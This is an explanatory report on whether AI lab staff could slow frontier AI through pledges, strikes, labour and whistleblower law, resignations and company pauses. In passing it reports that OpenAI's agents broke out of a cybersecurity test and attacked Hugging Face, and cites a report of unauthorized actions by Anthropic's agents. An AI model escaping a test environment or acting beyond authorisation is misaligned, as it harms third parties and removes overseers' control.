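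The leading case on that limit is the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). The ordinary legal definition of collective bargaining includes the allocation of work, which would naturally cover a right to refuse, but Parliament excluded that definition from compulsory recognition. The judges did read "relating to" broadly, so Jet2, a low-cost airline, had to negotiate about most of the pilots' proposed rostering rules, not only the hours in each contract. DeepMind's union might similarly argue that a guarantee against losing pay or a bonus for declining a project relates to pay, though nobody has tested this.

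In November 2010 the committee ordered Jet2 to recognise the pilots' union, and the judgment came in January 2017. Even after the judgment, Jet2 only had to negotiate with the union, not reach an agreement. If an employer breaks the bargaining procedure that the committee imposes, the only remedy is a court order to follow it.

A union can also strike for things that the employer need not discuss, and Nolan reports that the DeepMind campaign has included plans for "research strikes" on products such as Gemini. British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about their employment. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC sending the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal held that this was a political protest. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have created a lawful dispute by demanding a contract term that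 let its members refuse to work on such broadcasts. A House of Lords judge later warned that a union can't turn just any political quarrel into an employment dispute this way. The DeepMind union would be on safer legal ground striking for a right to refuse military work than for an end to Google's military contracts.

A new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google seems to be adjusting to a stronger union presence. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices.

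Even a written right to refuse has to define what counts as taking part. British law lets medical staff decline to participate in abortions on grounds of conscience. Two Catholic midwives in Glasgow argued that this right extended to supervising staff who took part, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it covered only hands-on involvement. If a court read an AI company's conscience clause in the same way, an engineer could refuse to adapt Gemini for a weapon but not to improve Gemini itself. Turner and the signatories of the 2018 pledge also disagree about whether such general work counts as taking part.

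German courts give more protection to employees who refuse work on grounds of conscience. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of a doctor dismissed by a drug company for refusing to work on a medicine against vomiting. The company had noted that soldiers might use it in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a genuine conflict of conscience into account and look for other work for the employee, but may dismiss him if it has no other work to offer. This protects refusers best at large companies, which can usually find them other work.

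### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, and someone who refuses to do the work may have nothing to report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law itself. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not protect someone who declines to work on a model.

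The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the protection further. It covers only dangers involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful federal government activity. An engineer at Google who objected to a lawful Pentagon use of Gemini would therefore get little help from SB 53.

Other laws do cover refusal. An older section of California's labour code bars employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in illegal activity, but that offers little help to an employee who objects to work under "all lawful uses" terms, which commit a company only to lawful activity. New York's labour law, as worded, also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something she reasonably believes to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is legal. An engineer in New York could try to rely on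 it when refusing dangerous AI work, though she would have to persuade a court that the danger was specific.

British law protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, in any country, and voids any contract term that would stop them, but it gives them no general right to refuse the work. DeepMind's lifelong ban on negative statements could not lawfully prevent such a report, but it might still deter a former employee from saying that a lawful contract is wrong. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that staff are demanding the right to warn the public after they leave.

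Regulators can act against such terms without waiting for an employee to sue. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over agreements that discouraged staff from reporting to the commission.

### Treaties and criminal law

Criminal law has the heaviest penalties, and unlike a pledge, it applies to people who promised nothing. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had knowingly sold Iraq an ingredient for mustard gas in the 1980s. He received 15 years, which an appeal court raised to 17. American customs officers had uncovered the trade in the late 1980s, but he fled to Iraq and stayed there until 2003. He had not made a weapon himself, so his case also suggests that a criminal court might count supplying an ingredient as "support".

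Treaties require governments to pass such laws and sometimes give them the means to find breaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention has international inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not. No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons.

### The pledges and their mechanisms

| Pledge | Who could notice a breach | What enforced it at the time | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Science Council, 1950 | Colleagues | Reputation | University ethics reviews, which the council requested in 2017 |
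| Göttingen, 1957 | Colleagues at a few institutes | Reputation | Treaty commitment, ratified in 1975 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Rival laboratories | Reputation | Conditions on NIH funding |
| Star Wars boycott, 1985 | Anyone with a list of grants | Reputation | Nothing |
| Biological weapons, 1988 | Almost nobody, if the work was secret | Reputation, beside the 1972 treaty | US criminal law, 1990 |
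| Weapons of mass destruction, 2001 | Employers and colleagues | Reputation, beside existing treaties | Nothing specific to the pledge |
| Elsevier boycott, 2012 | Anyone who reads the journals | Reputation | Nothing |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Other specialised teams | Reputation | US funding pause, then review of each project |
| DeepMind's sale terms, 2014 | A few insiders | Perhaps a contract, never published | Google's 2018 principles, without the weapons ban since 2025 |
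| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | Clinics, advisers and colleagues | Reputation; Chinese guidelines without a penalty | Chinese criminal law, 2021 |
| KAIST's assurance, 2018 | KAIST staff and partners | Threat of a renewed boycott | Nothing |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | Employees, if they knew of the contract | Internal review and staff protest | Google dropped the weapons ban in 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2018 | Anyone, for announced contracts only | Reputation | No treaty in force |
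| Robot makers, 2022 | Journalists and buyers | Terms of sale at some companies | Nothing |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Few people yet, since nobody can do the work | Reputation; funders' own decisions | Advice from a UNESCO committee, 2025 |

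## Pledges and resignations over frontier AI

Tens of thousands of people have signed public statements about the dangers of frontier AI since 2023, but none of the main statements contains an explicit promise by the signatories to stop their own work. Those who have given up such work did so individually, and the few pauses in training so far were temporary and chosen by companies.

### What the signatories asked for

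On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to cover every key developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, with governments imposing it if the companies didn't arrange it quickly. The institute lists 31,810 signatures.

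Most of the letter's signatories had no laboratory to pause. The few who did were asking themselves as well as their competitors to pause, so for them the letter was close to a conditional pledge.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. But he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, and nothing suggests he was acting on it. In May Google announced it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most standard tests.

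| Text | Date | Whom the signatories asked to act | Promise about their own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | AI laboratories, then governments | None, except by implication for people who ran a laboratory |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | Governments | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | Whoever could impose a ban, in practice governments | None |
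| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | March 2026 | Governments and companies | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | The US government | None |

The red lines call gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach an agreement, and by early December none appeared close. The organisations behind the Pro-Human declaration include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. They can pressure politicians, but a promise by their members not to build superintelligence would mean little, because hardly any of them would be able to build it.

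Some laboratory researchers signed the superintelligence statement, but the heads of the leading companies did not. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement*, an online essay, argues that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei should sign, since all three have said that they would slow down if they could or that they wished for more time. If they all signed, none of them could keep saying that the others would never agree. Amodei, at least, seems to disagree with the statement itself. He wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants development to go more slowly.

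### Musk and xAI

Elon Musk was among the best-known signatories of the pause letter. He had incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter came out. He announced the company in July, within the period of the proposed six-month pause, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Musk did not clearly violate the letter's wording. xAI reported that GPT-4 still beat the first Grok model on its comparison tests. A new company can hire staff, buy chips and catch up without training anything better than GPT-4, and a pause by the leaders makes catching up easier. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, was in a similar position when he signed. Four weeks later, his company released a set of language models far smaller than GPT-4.

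Both men may have been sincere. But the letter shows that signing does little to restrain people who can't yet build anything that would exceed the limit. xAI has since trained several stronger versions of Grok.

### The staff letter of July 2026

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies, the people who could most directly slow frontier AI, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown.

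The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic; Shengjia Zhao of Meta; and Amodei. The early list had 1,171 names. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, later put the total at more than 1,300.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, relays the objection that the signatories' own companies could simply stop. This objection is stronger here than against most open letters, because some of the signatories run the research they are worried about. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered in a comment beside his signature that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing a joint mechanism without waiting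 for the government.

Another objection is that established companies gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). An employee who signs something the employer endorses takes little risk. The letter is good evidence of what senior researchers fear, but not of how many would give anything up.

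### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast quantities of data. OpenAI lists him as a core contributor to GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, according to 笛苇 (2026) in the Chinese magazine article *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师*. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026, drawn by its reputation for safety. He gave up his shares by leaving after four months, because Anthropic's staff begin to earn them after six. Ten weeks later the company listed on the stock market in the largest share offering on record.

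Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be careful. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he believes that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) recounts that his specific disagreement with Anthropic's leaders was over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race. He didn't claim that his departure would slow anything. He said he left partly because of "a feeling of hopelessness about the future" and had no idea what he would do next.

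His post had 170 million views within about ten days, and dozens of people in the industry supported it. On 12 September, four days after it appeared, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk soon publicly backed the idea. Altman told Fortune that he could pause training if necessary.

There is no good evidence that Coxon's post changed Amodei's mind, though it may have affected when he published and how many people paid attention. He gave the speed of progress since the summer as the first of his two reasons for the change. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The staff letter, which Amodei signed, had come out the same month.

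### Where people went after leaving

Others had left laboratories over safety before Coxon. A resignation reduces the labour available to frontier AI only if the person doesn't go on to do similar work elsewhere.

| Who | Left | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI, from late 2020 | Founded Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Retired from industry to warn about AI |
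| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic the same month to work on safety |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Undecided |

Of the five, Coxon is the clearest case of someone who was training frontier models and stopped. Hinton was 75 when he left, and Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting and policy. Amodei's departure created another frontier laboratory, Anthropic, though he would say a more careful one. Coxon now accuses Anthropic of having "largely initiated" the race towards AI that improves itself. If that is true, the best-known walkout over safety sped up the race.

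Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares. His refusal led to a change for employees who left after him, as OpenAI dropped the terms once the press reported them in May 2024.

### Agreeing and staying

About an hour after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was right. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, as did his colleague Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and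 wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Neither had promised to leave, so they broke no promise by staying. Their position also differs from Coxon's because they work on safety. If Hubinger resigned, Anthropic would still train its next model, with one fewer person trying to make it safe. The same argument supports George taking the chemical weapons job, but it is more convincing here because Hubinger was hired to reduce the danger, while George would only have done the harmful work more slowly.

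A company that can't make a model behave may not be able to sell it, so safety work also speeds up development. For this reason, Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a strike by safety researchers alone would have considerable impact. There is some support for this in what happened in August, when OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed only under tighter controls, which people had to build. If he is right, safety researchers have more power to slow AI than they usually suppose, which weakens their excuse for not using it.

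Drake Thomas, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving. He presumably stays because he believes that leaving alone would achieve less than that, or that he does more good inside the company. A promise to leave together would give people who think like him a reason to reconsider.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

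In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause, which had applied regardless of what competitors did. But Anthropic had written the conditions, judged whether it met them and could change them. It is not known to have paused under the promise, which was in force for two and a half years.

Anthropic was not the only company to weaken or drop a promise to pause. The campaign site *Do not accept* cites a July 2026 assessment in which the Future of Life Institute found that four of the companies it graded had done so.

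Anthropic has paused or delayed more work since it dropped the promise than it is known to have done before. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and evaluations around the start of September. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, or longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no particular incident prompted the decision. The company's new policy doesn't seem to have required the delay.

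A six-week delay matters at Anthropic's pace. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, so six weeks at that rate would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did then. The actual loss will be smaller, because the company's researchers can keep preparing the run and improving existing models. OpenAI's restraint was also limited. Nolan reports that on 28 August, soon after its two-week halt, it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

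So although a firm promise produced no known pause, a company without one paused twice. The most likely explanation is that the danger became much more visible in the summer of 2026, and a company that had kept the old promise might have paused for longer. Still, this suggests that a written promise is a poor guide to whether a company will stop. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no test for deciding that.

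### The pledge that nobody has signed

No group of laboratory staff is known to have jointly pledged to stop work, with or without conditions. Two events in the autumn of 2026 could be mistaken for such a pledge. In September, about 14,000 contracted security guards at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a public walkout on 20 October, and its listed partners were campaign groups and a nurses' union.

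*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory signed. They could take leave or do only safety research at work. A survey would first find out which values of N and K researchers would accept. A website would then publish the number of signatures at each laboratory without naming the laboratory. The idea came partly from the biologists who gave up work on mirror life.

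The pledge would take effect only if at least N people signed at each of the seven companies on the suggested list: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N were 100, and 500 people signed at each of six companies but only 40 at the seventh, 3,040 people would have signed and nobody would have to stop. The staff of the least willing company can therefore block the pledge, though the author would still count the published totals as a gain. Dropping the Chinese companies would make the threshold easier to reach, but the author wonders whether Western researchers would still sign.

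The post is frank about other obstacles:

- A researcher who walks out may be fired, and some could not afford months without pay.
- Foreign staff on an American H-1B work visa would have about 60 days to find a new sponsor. Around two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though many of them now have permanent residence or citizenship.
- Researchers in China might face the attention of their government as well as their employer.
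- Organisers need to check that signatories really work where they say, and the author knows of no way to do this without some risk of exposing them.

In November, Abu Baker suggested a shorter plan, a strike of two weeks to a month at all the major companies, during which researchers would lobby for an international agreement. He thought a strike could still succeed if it happened within perhaps six to twelve months. He wanted others to criticise the idea. Nobody appears to have organised either plan.

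### How many people would have to stop

The number of people needed to build a frontier model depends on whether anyone has built something like it before. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, Altman said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all the company's effort. His colleague Alex Paino estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4, which had been the company's best model two years earlier.

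A staff walkout would delay the next model, because hundreds of people have to work out how to build it. It could do almost nothing about models that already exist, and once one company had reached a new level, a small team elsewhere might follow.

The few dozen people who lead training runs at each company would matter most. Some of them seem worried, since the chief scientists of several companies signed the staff letter.

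### Whether AI systems could take their place

Researchers' main fear about their own leverage is that AI will replace them. CNN, as relayed by Slashdot, quotes a researcher who recently left a top AI company and expects staff to lose bargaining power because models will be able to do many of their jobs equally well.

The best direct measurement comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. It has eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI laboratories work on. For each problem, the model chooses which experiments to run, a separate coding agent runs them and reports the results, and the model chooses what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts did the same, with at least two on each problem. *TasteVal* measures how much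 computing a researcher needs to reach a given score, so one who needs half as much counts as twice as good.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The figure is uncertain because there were so few problems, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that, while their final scores have kept doubling about every fifteen months. Efficiency matters more to employers that are short of chips, as frontier companies usually are, and final scores matter more to those short of good results.

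The models didn't have to choose the problem, which is a large part of a senior researcher's job. They also didn't have to persuade anybody, manage an expensive training run, or decide when to abandon it. TasteVal suggests that a company could replace much of its experiment design work if the people who do it left, but not that it could replace the people who decide what to work on.

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method, and the twofold estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes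 other companies' models.

AI tools that make researchers faster let fewer of them keep a project going. If a company has 200 people on a project that needs 150, the project stops when 51 leave. If AI doubled what each person got done, the project would need only 75 people, and 126 would have to leave to stop it. Stopping a project by refusing to work on it therefore gets harder each time the tools improve, even if no researcher ever loses a job to them. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, which supports Abu Baker's sense that a strike would have to come soon.

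### Rivals at home and in China

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk starting one alone. The risk of going first depends on how long the slowdown lasts.

Amodei estimates, according to ABC News, that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A reply to Abu Baker's post gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026, which reached a score on a combined benchmark index that an American model had first passed exactly six months earlier. A comment on the May proposal puts the less careful American companies about two to five months behind the leaders.

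On these figures, a company could stop for a few weeks by itself and probably keep its place, as Anthropic is now trying to do. A pause of a few months would require the three leading American companies to stop together. A longer pause would also require xAI and Meta, and a pause of a year would require the Chinese companies as well. So Abu Baker has a point that a one-month slowdown requires no agreement with China, but a month may not be long enough to solve the problem everyone is worried about.

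Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. The estimates above are based on Chinese companies continuing at full speed, so they overstate the danger.

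### Who would notice a breach

Colleagues could easily see whether a signatory had resigned, but they would find it much harder to tell whether someone who stayed was doing only safety research, as claimed, because the same experiment can make a model both better behaved and more useful.

Outsiders have even less to go on when a company promises to pause. The public knows about the pauses of 2026 because the companies announced them. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. This concern is sensible, and it would apply to almost any check on a paused company.

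Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees, and Altman and Musk have agreed. These evaluators could see whether a training run had started. For whole countries, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracking AI chips and capping the size of training runs. A pledge about training runs is much easier to check than a pledge about research, because training runs need chips, which can be counted.

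Researchers who keep their pledges currently risk more than those who break them. A researcher who resigned could lose a salary, shares and perhaps the right to stay in the country, while one who signed and kept working would lose some friends. Companies that break their pledges face only embarrassment, which didn't stop several from changing their policies. A law could change this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator. Amodei wants a narrower law that would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

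### The case that staff could slow it down

The argument starts from the small number of people who know how to train the next model and from events at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff threatened to quit and got Altman reinstated days after the board had dismissed him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the threat although he had voted for the dismissal.

But the staff used that power to defeat OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to restrain the company by putting its mission above its profits. In their letter, the employees complained that directors had told them the company's destruction could be "consistent with the mission". They also had a valuable share sale to protect. The episode shows that staff can force a company to change course within days when they agree, but not that they would agree on slowing down, which would cost them money.

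Investors could also give staff some leverage by selling shares when important people leave, but there is little evidence on whether they would. Anthropic wasn't listed when Coxon resigned, and it raised $81 billion in November despite his warning. Its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. One day's trading can't show why people bought, but it gives no sign that a short pause for safety ruins a company, which is what executives often fear.

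The most persuasive evidence is that management already partly agrees. In 2018 and 2026, Google employees tried to stop something their executives wanted. But Amodei, Altman and Musk all say publicly that they want to go more slowly, and Nolan attributes the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the staff letter. Staff who push for a slowdown would give executives an excuse to do what they say they want.

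If this case is right, staff should sign a conditional pledge soon. It should cover the few hundred people who lead training at the three leading companies, because a month's pause wouldn't require anyone else. It should also have a fixed end, like the seven-month halt on recombinant DNA, and forbid something colleagues can see, such as starting a pretraining run above a stated size. A pledge to avoid "model advancement" would leave each signatory to decide what counts.

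### The case that they could not

But nobody has signed the pledge proposed on a forum in May, which would require a sacrifice. More than a thousand employees did sign a letter that required none. Some of them may never have heard of the pledge. Others may be waiting for their colleagues to sign, which a conditional pledge could fix. Many probably think, as Amodei does, that careful people should keep building. A conditional pledge won't persuade them, however many signatures it requires, because they don't want their colleagues to stop either.

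Even after a successful walkout, the company would still have its chips, its existing models and AI systems that can design experiments. A comment on the May proposal describes the worst case, in which progress depends mostly on computing power and data, and researchers matter little. METR's work is some evidence against that, since METR is confident that growth in computing doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. But AI assistance seems to explain most of the acceleration, and the company would keep that too.

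The effect of resignations would also depend on who left. Coxon was unusual in working on pretraining. If most of those who left were already working on safety, the companies would carry on with fewer people doing that work.

If this case is right, staff should use their remaining influence to secure rules that don't depend on them, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have tried to do. They could press for outside evaluators, chip tracking and a legal limit on training while they are still hard to replace. A pledge could still help to enforce such rules. Employees might promise to resign publicly if their own company started a training run that it had announced it would delay. This would be a much smaller commitment than a general strike and wouldn't need cooperation from rivals, and employees are best placed to know whether the run has started.
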